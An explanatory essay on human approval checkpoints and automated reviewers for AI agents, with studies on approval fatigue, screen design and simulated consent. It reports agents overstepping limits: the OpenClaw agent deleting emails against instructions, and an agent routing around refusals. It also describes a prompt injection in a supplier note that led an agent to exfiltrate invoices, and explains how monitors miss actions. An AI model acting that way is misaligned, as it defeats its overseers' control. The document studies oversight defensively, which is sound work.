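Suppose the assistant has written a notice to a shop's 1,000 customers. There is a 70% chance that they will accept it, which gains the shop $1 per customer, and a 30% chance that it will annoy them, which loses $4 per customer. Sending it to everyone has an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 4,000 = −$500. If the assistant first sends it to 20 people, and their replies show which case is true, it can stop after losing $80 if the notice annoys them. Sending the notice in stages therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 80 = $676.

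A small trial is likely to miss rare problems, even when it catches common ones. If one in ten customers reacts angrily, a trial with 20 people has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If one in a hundred does, the chance is only 18%, although the full list of 1,000 would include ten. The assistant must also give customers time to respond, because someone who closes her account after a week may seem satisfied after an hour.

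The assistant could order a few lamps from the second supplier before paying the full deposit. This would test whether he has stock and delivers on time. It would show less about his honesty, because a supplier who hopes for a large order has a reason to handle a small one well.

Delayed sending provides different information, such as the owner's real reaction instead of a simulated one. If the assistant puts the threat in an outbox at nine and schedules it for the evening, she can read the draft and object. She can also delete it if the supplier calls at noon and says a flood has ruined his warehouse. The delay doesn't show how he would react to the threat, since he hasn't read it, and if nobody checks the outbox, it only postpones the message.

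Some actions have no harmless small version. The shop has one main supplier, so sending a threat to one recipient as a trial is already the whole action. Even a milder threat, such as a hint that the owner is "reviewing" the contract, may be enough to make the supplier look for other customers. Sending a private file to even one outsider discloses it, and customers who receive a trial price can tell the others. The people in a trial also bear its harm without having agreed to take part. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip was a single form on one website, so limiting the model to one submission would not have prevented it.

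## How an approval checkpoint works

An approval checkpoint holds an agent's action until an authorised person allows it. If someone at Anthropic had read the false murder tip before the model submitted it, they could have stopped the submission. How well a checkpoint protects people depends on details such as what the approver sees and whether the agent can change the action after approval.

### From proposal to execution

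Suppose the shop assistant proposes a message threatening to end the supplier's contract. A complete checkpoint has seven steps:

1. The system sorts the action by its consequences. Reading the order history can go ahead, but the threat is irreversible, so it needs approval.
2. The system holds the message in a queue that the assistant can't release.
3. It shows the owner the exact recipient and text, along with the expected effects.
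4. It checks that whoever answers may approve this action. An employee might have authority over reminders but not threats.
5. It binds the approval to the recipient and text that the owner saw.
6. It cancels the approval if the assistant doesn't use it within a set time.
7. It sends the message once and records the text, the approver, what her screen showed and the result.

Mistakes in the first step are serious because an action the system wrongly sorts as harmless never reaches a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 read tool descriptions and label what each tool could do, such as spend money or delete something. A rule forbidding one kind of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the model was confident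 about the remaining mistakes. The model also labelled tools without seeing what an agent would use them for, so it couldn't have distinguished a threat from a reminder sent with the same email tool.

The third step should separate facts, such as the recipient and text, from predictions, such as "he will probably ship by Friday", and the screen should label the predictions. A summary such as "Contact the supplier about the delay" would omit the threat.

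The fourth step must stop the agent from approving its own actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a second model to review actions, the default rules block Claude from approving its own proposed code changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rules also block Claude from sending keystrokes to the window it runs in, which it could use to change its own permissions.

Without the fifth step, the assistant could get approval for one draft and then send another. To prevent this, the system can compute a short code from the exact recipient and text when the owner approves them, and compute it again before sending. If the codes differ, the message needs new approval. As a related safeguard, Claude Code can deny an action if another program changes the action's input after the review.

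The approval must also identify what the action will affect. An approval to "delete everything in this folder" covers more files if someone adds to the folder after the owner agrees. Claude Code's reviewer blocks certain deletion commands if it can't determine which folder they refer to, and can allow them once Claude writes out the folder's location.

An approval should expire because circumstances change. If the owner approves the threat at nine and the supplier calls about a flood at noon, the assistant shouldn't be able to send the threat at three. The system could cancel the approval after an hour, or as soon as the supplier makes contact. An approval should also cover only one delivery. If the connection fails during sending, the assistant may not know whether the message arrived, and an automatic retry could deliver it twice.

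### The deleted emails

An instruction to ask first is not an approval checkpoint, because the agent can still act without approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

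The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. She said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The test inbox couldn't reveal this fault because it was too small to trigger compaction.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. The reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. The agent also saved the rule in its memory file, but a saved rule is only an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

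An enforced gate doesn't depend on the model's memory. If the harness (the program that carries out tool calls) refuses any deletion without a valid approval, the emails will stay in place even if the model forgets the rule and requests hundreds of deletions.

Many agents have both gates and instructions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let users limit what the agent can access, and 14 let users write policies. These policies are often in ordinary language, and Wang and colleagues point out that enforcing them then depends on the model's compliance.

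A gate also controls only the actions that pass through it. Blocking an email program's delete button doesn't help if the agent can write a script that deletes the same emails. The operator can prevent this by keeping the email password in the gate's software, where the agent can't read it.

### Actions, plans and rules

The owner can give approval at different times, and each arrangement has its own weakness.

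| What handles the decision | Example from the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The owner reads every message before it goes out | She may get so many requests that she stops reading them |
| Approval of a plan | She agrees to a reminder, then a call, then another supplier | The details may change after she agrees |
| A standing rule | "Always ask before spending more than $100" | The rule may not suit a later case |
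| An automated reviewer | A second model allows the reminder and refers the threat to her | The reviewer may see permission where she gave none |

Approving a plan lets the owner see how its steps fit together. A deposit to a second supplier may look sensible by itself but not if the first has just promised to deliver. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude normally can't edit the user's code until the user approves its plan. The user can then choose to review each edit or have auto mode review later actions. Approving the plan therefore doesn't authorise a fixed list of commands. The shop's system should likewise ask again before an irreversible step, because a plan to "write firmly to the supplier" doesn't specify the wording.

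Standing rules can settle decisions in advance, but people may still prefer to be asked each time. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Each person still had to decide on an average of 10.9 actions, compared with 18 for people who approved every action individually, and Yan found no reliable saving in total time.

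Choosing "Ask" is reasonable when one rule covers both a delivery reminder and a public announcement. It would be easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as "Send the standard reminder when an order is a week late, but never mention the contract."

Yan also distinguishes what a task authorises from what a user prefers. If someone tells an agent to book an airport ride, the task authorises the payment, but the person may still want to see the price first. Someone who generally lets an agent spend small amounts has not, by doing so, asked it to buy travel insurance. A rule based only on the kind of action can permit overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for.

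### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic developed auto mode because users were approving almost every request, 97% of them by August 2026. That month, Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) and later extended it to most Claude apps.

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. It suspends rules that would let Claude run almost any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Next, it allows most read-only actions and edits within the project folder. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.

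Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning, which reverses most of the mistaken blocks but also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or most of what the tools return. This prevents Claude from persuading it that a dangerous action is safe, and keeps hostile instructions on a webpage from reaching it directly. But the classifier may lack relevant facts. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input may not show whether Claude found that name in a list or invented it. Anthropic tried including the missing material, but the classifier then did worse at catching overreach.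 When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The classifier follows deliberately strict rules to judge whether the user has authorised an action. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. To lift a block, the user must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers one action. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked in auto mode whatever the user says.

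In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. In the shop, a similar reviewer might treat "Sort out the late delivery" as permission for the threat.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude continues with the rest of its work.

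This fallback catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the classifier allows the first time. So Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can set an "ask" rule that requires their approval for particular actions even in auto mode. The shop owner would need such a rule for messages to her supplier.

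She should put that rule in the settings, where a rule that forbids an action remains in force. The classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't send anything yet", but it rereads them from the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them, as Yue believes happened to her instruction.

### OpenAI's confirmations and reviews

OpenAI also combines human confirmation with automated review. Its *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent. The company's document on the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking has a section on user confirmations when the model operates a computer. Such confirmations are only as reliable as the process that identifies critical actions. If the model makes that decision, it can fail to request confirmation, as Yue's agent did.

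OpenAI added automated review to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and must request permission to do anything outside it. A separate agent then reviews the request, considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they separated the two roles because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle to get around.

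An example of the process covers 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers misled it, and it does not review what Codex does inside the sandbox. For the shop, the sandbox boundary would have to separate the assistant's drafts from everything that reaches other people. If the sandbox included a working email account, the assistant could send the threat without review.

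### Whether a simulated yes is permission

Even when the assistant can predict the owner's answer, it has reason to ask her, because her own yes gives it authority to send the message and makes her responsible for the decision. Suppose her digital twin, whose predictions are right 95% of the time, predicts that she would approve the threat. That is strong evidence that she would, but if the assistant sent the threat on that basis alone and the supplier left, she could complain that nobody had asked her.

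The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in *The Original Position* (1973), which criticises using an imagined contract to justify principles of justice. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". In his example, a man doesn't know the value of his painting on Monday and would sell it for $100 if someone offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

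Better prediction doesn't affect this argument. Even if the man would certainly have sold the painting on Monday, he didn't sell it. A perfect copy of the shop owner doesn't affect the argument either. If the copy were a person, it might be able to give permission for itself, but not for her, just as an identical twin can't sign a contract for a sibling.

Dworkin accepted that the reasons why someone would have agreed can still matter. The owner would approve a delivery reminder because it is useful and does little harm. Those are good reasons to send it whether or not anyone simulates her approval, but they are much weaker for sending a threat.

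Treating a simulated yes as permission could also hide who is responsible. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A digital twin can't fill that role. Ahmed reports that the researcher Kate Crawford calls companies' habit of blaming an algorithm "accountability laundering". An operator who told the shop owner "Your twin approved it" would be shifting blame in much the same way.

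Standing permissions let an assistant act without asking, but they are consistent with the argument because the owner grants them herself. If she has said, "Send a reminder when an order is a week late", the assistant can do so while she is asleep, and only has to judge whether an order is covered. She could even say, "Do whatever you predict I would approve." A prediction would then be enough to authorise some actions, because she chose that arrangement and can end it. Such a vague instruction probably would not cover threatening a supplier she has used for ten years, since she may never have imagined that the assistant would consider it.

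Emergencies are harder to handle because waiting for permission can itself cause serious harm. If a pipe bursts in the shop while the owner is on a plane, the assistant should probably call a plumber. Her likely approval matters, but the call is justified mainly because the damage is growing and she can't be reached. Those reasons also limit what the assistant may do, so it can pay to stop the leak but shouldn't order a new bathroom. It should tell her what happened as soon as possible.

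Doctors similarly treat unconscious patients without consent when delay would be dangerous, but a patient's known refusal can rule this out. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian court held a doctor liable for giving blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness to save her life, because she carried a card refusing transfusions. By the same reasoning, a simulated approval shouldn't override an owner's actual refusal.

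### Patients who cannot answer

Relying on predicted wishes is most justified when patients have lost the ability to decide and left no clear instructions. Someone else, often a relative, then has to choose, and in many places that person is expected under law or medical ethics to choose as the patient would have. Relatives often don't know what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies and found that people deciding for a patient predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

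Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use survey data on the choices of people with similar characteristics to estimate which treatment a patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as writings and earlier medical decisions. Supporters argue that better predictions would more often give patients the treatment they want and spare relatives some of the distress of guessing.

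One objection is that a prediction from age, sex or religion doesn't respect the patient as an individual, because it ignores her own reasons. A model trained on her writings would partly answer this objection only if it captured something particular to her. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were barely better than demographic facts at predicting a person's exact answers to new questions. Very ill people may also want something different from what they wrote when healthy. Relatives face the same difficulties, though, so these objections don't show that families would do better without a predictor.

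The case for these predictors is strong if they advise the person with the authority to decide. A relative can consider the prediction, add what they know and take responsibility for the choice. The case is weaker if the predictor makes the decision itself, unless the patient agreed to that while she still could. Neither arrangement justifies simulating the shop owner's permission, because the owner can answer the question herself at half past twelve.

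### The third party's consent

The owner's approval covers only what she has the right to decide. She can authorise her assistant to send a message in her name, but she can't consent on the supplier's behalf. Many messages don't need his consent, such as a complaint about a late delivery. But changing the terms of the contract or publishing the supplier's confidential prices may need his agreement as well as hers, and the checkpoint should request both.

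Her approval also doesn't make his reaction easier to predict. If there was a 50% chance before she pressed "approve" that he would ship by Friday, there still is afterwards. She has accepted responsibility for taking the risk, but some of the harm may fall on people who had no say, such as the supplier's employees.

### Sign-off by doctors and Article 14

Medicine has long had checkpoints of this kind. For example, a trainee or nurse may prepare a treatment plan that a senior doctor must sign before anyone acts on it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a similar arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google system. The system interviewed actors playing patients but could not give them individual medical advice. It then sent a physician a summary of the case, possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message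 to the patient. The physician, who could edit these, decided what to tell the patient.

In 60 scenarios, g-AMIE's interviews and proposals were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restriction, and the final decisions were better too. The comparison probably understates the clinicians' abilities, because they don't normally have to withhold advice. The arrangement depends on the system recognising what counts as individual advice, because the patient hears whatever it says in the interview before the physician signs off.

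Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

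Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. Reversing a decision afterwards may be enough when a system wrongly rejects a job application and the employer can reconsider it, but it comes too late for a message that someone has already read. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, for instance in law enforcement, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

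## How well people approve and refuse an agent's actions

The earlier calculation of what a question is worth assumed that the shop owner always answers correctly. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people stop an agent's bad actions when a system asks for their approval. The share ranged from about one in seven to about three in four, depending on what people had to judge and what the screen showed them.

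### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests. That doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and someone who reads every request will still approve 97% of them if that many are harmless. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different approach.

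Many users had also chosen to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

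The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People also did worse in long sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

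Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones either reviewer would have blocked.

Anthropic's data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These people were doing their own work, but they chose which kind of review to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The harm ratings also came from a model.

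These results are consistent with Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because a developer checking one important change is in a very different position from one answering the sixtieth request of the day.

### Overreach that people approve

Yan's participants had no software background, and seven of the 18 actions in their simulated day were overreach. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

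Of these 34 people, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other five actions, which included reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

For a second group of 44 people, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight harmless ones and referred the other ten to people, including all seven cases of overreach. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach. A better automated filter can't help much if people approve the overreach it refers to them.

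The third group, of 35 people, set standing rules in advance and blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions (39.6%). They had mostly chosen "ask", so the system sent them 199 of the 245 actions for approval during the day, and they approved 133. Only 15 actions went through under an "allow" rule.

Some people approved the kind of action they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle several example actions. They approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an example they had answered with "never".

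Yan's study can't show why the rule-setters approved so much. They saw requests only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so the people most opposed to an action may have already blocked it with a "never" rule. But that doesn't explain why more overreach went through in total, even after counting the blocked actions. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among those assigned at random.

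The 59.6% figure does not measure the participants' accuracy, because a user may welcome an action that goes beyond her request. If she agrees to a $12 travel insurance policy, for example, she has authorised it. Excluding the popular call to the airport, people who reviewed each action individually blocked about 68% of the overreach. The money and the private messages were imaginary, so approving an action had no consequences.

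### What the screen shows

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on earlier steps that the approval request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone gives no sign of the problem.

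Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 such requests on one of four screens, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
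| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment contained material from the full invoice records and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It didn't say that this broke the user's rule, so the volunteer still had to compare the planned action with the user's limit, which was quoted on the screen.

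Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120 when a sentence spelled out the consequence, compared with a plain log of the same facts. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the clearer wording may have made no difference.

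People also became slightly more suspicious of legitimate requests as the screens got fuller, but this explains little of the improvement. Between the first screen and the last, approvals of legitimate requests fell by about 6 points, while approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31. On each of the two fullest screens, people still approved 7 of 30 requests whose violations depended on several earlier steps.

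Software must also work out an action's consequence before it can show it to people. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it had too little information to judge the other six. They didn't test whether people would notice if the consequence shown on the screen was wrong.

In the shop, the most detailed screen would show the threat beside the owner's rule, "never mention the contract", and highlight the sentence that mentions the contract.

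### Why people click through

Public bug reports show how approval fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Inadequate review by the user was one of the causes in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request hadn't told the user enough to make a decision. Some reports had both problems.

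A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code inside that file. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't reveal what that code does. People rarely report approvals that cause no trouble, so reports can't show how often approval fails.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their habits through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

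About three quarters of those surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, though they may have overestimated how careful they were.

People can also put effort into a review and still misjudge how well they did it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

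Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success than confidence. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Programming skill also seemed to help, but the groups were small. The six beginners had a success rate of 16.7%, and the seven advanced programmers had a success rate of 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

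A visible mistake by the agent made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. The programmers found a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the checks had failed, and in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that even one correct task can restore people's trust.

People can also trust an agent's plan too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent would do. Someone who reads a plan thoroughly may therefore pay too little attention to the actions that follow.

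These habits matter for any system that learns from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. If developers trained the shop owner's digital twin on her clicks, it might learn that she approves everything. It could then predict her next click accurately without revealing what she wants.

Refusals can be ambiguous as well. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and seemed to find a way around him. If the owner refuses a threatening email, the assistant might send the supplier a text message instead, or a milder hint about the contract. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose whether to refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. The owner could then tell the assistant not to put any pressure on the supplier.

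### Fewer requests with more information

The experiments gave very different results partly because they tested different tasks. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work when a single dangerous command appeared among routine ones. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. People who frequently see unsafe requests have more reason to keep looking for them. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be a greater danger when unsafe requests are rare, as they are in most real work.

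Expertise can't be the main explanation, because the professional testers did worst. The wording probably mattered more. Anyone can understand "add $12 travel insurance", but the effect of a shell command may be unclear even to a programmer. In all these experiments, people had little to lose from a mistake. They might be more careful with their own money or files at risk, but they would also face the deadlines that Salerno and colleagues' interviewees blamed for careless approvals.

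Together, the results favour asking people less often and telling them more each time. The evidence for telling them more is stronger, because Hossain and colleagues directly varied the information people received. The evidence for asking less often comes mainly from the decline during Anthropic's sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the same idea with simulated reviewers who become less reliable under a heavy load, but Turan has not yet tested it on people.

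Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to help people block overreach. In Yan's study, participants for whom a model had screened out harmless actions answered 10 requests instead of 18, but they blocked no more overreach. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much, though, and the testers in Anthropic's study sometimes faced more than 50 requests.

An agent can ask for approval less often if it works first and then shows the user what changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had to respond less often. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it itself.

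The shop could use this for the stock spreadsheet, where the owner would see the old and new figures together and accept or discard the changes. It wouldn't work for the threat or the deposit, because she has to decide on those before they take effect. But if the assistant stopped asking her about every cell in the spreadsheet, she would have more attention left for the message.

### What a fallible approver is worth

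Now suppose that the owner approves every threat that is right but stops only a share s of those that are wrong. With p again the probability that the threat is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't and an asking cost of 5, asking is worth

pG − (1 − p)(1 − s)L − 5.

As before, let G = 100 and L = 900, and let p = 0.8. The table uses the rates at which Anthropic's testers and automated reviewer stopped dangerous commands. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people stop bad threats to suppliers.

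| What the assistant does | Share of wrong threats stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the threat without asking | 0% | −100 |
| Asks a reviewer like the testers | 13.6% | about −81 |
| Does nothing | 100% | 0 |
| Asks a reviewer like the automated one | 89% | about 55 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | 100% | 75 |

In this example, a reviewer who approves almost everything is still better than no reviewer (−81 versus −100), but dropping the threat is better than asking such a reviewer. Asking is better than dropping the threat only if the reviewer stops more than about 58% of the wrong threats.

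The assistant therefore shouldn't propose riskier actions just because a person will check them. With a perfect reviewer, proposing a threat is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of being right. With a reviewer like the testers, the chance must be above about 89%, barely below the 90% at which sending the threat without asking would be better than doing nothing. With a reviewer who stops 89% of wrong threats, it must be above about 52%.

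Real reviewers also refuse some good actions. If they stop a share s of wrong actions and approve a share a of right ones, the first term becomes apG. With the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, asking is worth about −31 with the short description, 7 with the log and 20 with the consequence spelled out. The difference between 7 and 20 is as uncertain as the experimental result behind it, but the calculation shows that a better screen can determine whether asking is worthwhile.

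The automated reviewer could block some bad drafts before the owner sees them, so that she has fewer to judge. Its higher rate doesn't mean that it should replace her. That rate was measured on dangerous computer commands, and the reviewer might be much worse at recognising a threat that would ruin a business relationship. It also can't give permission on her behalf.

### Predicting the supplier's reaction

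Even an owner who reads every word may approve the wrong message, because she also has to predict how the supplier will react. Suppose that she would object to half of the wrong threats on reading them, and that the other half are wrong only because the supplier would leave. If she stops only the first half, s is 0.5 and asking her is worth −15. A clearer screen wouldn't help her unless it added information about the supplier.

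People are often poor at predicting which messages will persuade others. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by people who work in politics with forecasts by the general public. The test used 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Both groups did only slightly better than chance.

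Forecasts about behaviour can be especially unreliable. In *When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public*, 242 academics, 574 members of the public and smaller groups of officials and communicators predicted the effects of 11 climate interventions, probably the same ones Li and Ji used to test language models. The academics did better than the public but no better than a simple rule. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which reports the experiment, says that no group predicted the effects on behaviour accurately compared with simple rules such as "no effect". Simulated people were similarly poor at predicting effects on behaviour.

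People can also have a sensible reason to expect an effect and still be wrong. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, 199 people read the messages patients had received and predicted how many patients would get vaccinated after each. They expected the offer of a free ride to the pharmacy to work best, but adding that offer to a reminder made no difference.

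In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions correlated with the real effects, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group expected the messages to work better than they did. An owner who similarly overestimated how well threats work would approve too many of them.

The kind of experience an approver has may also matter. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked, while academics identified more of those that didn't. When the shop loses nine times as much from a wrong threat as it gains from a right one, it most needs an approver who can recognise the threats that will fail.

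Knowing what a message is supposed to mean can make it harder to judge how someone else will read it. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, people who knew that a speaker was being sarcastic tended to assume that a less informed reader would notice too. Similarly, the owner may know that she would never end the contract and expect the supplier, who has only the text, to read the threat to end it as firmness.

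Trying harder to imagine another person's point of view may not be enough to predict it accurately. *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* cites research in which taking another person's perspective reduced self-centred errors but didn't reliably improve accuracy. Feedback worked better in experiments on sarcasm, where people made more accurate predictions after learning how readers had understood earlier messages.

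Most of these studies concern averages over large groups of strangers, but the owner has dealt with this supplier for ten years. She may know that he ignores reminders but always answers the phone, or that he once dropped a customer over a rude letter. That could make her forecast much better than a stranger's, though none of these studies tested people on someone they had known so long. The approval screen could help by showing how he responded to earlier complaints, and the assistant could record his reaction to each new message so that it and the owner can learn from wrong forecasts.
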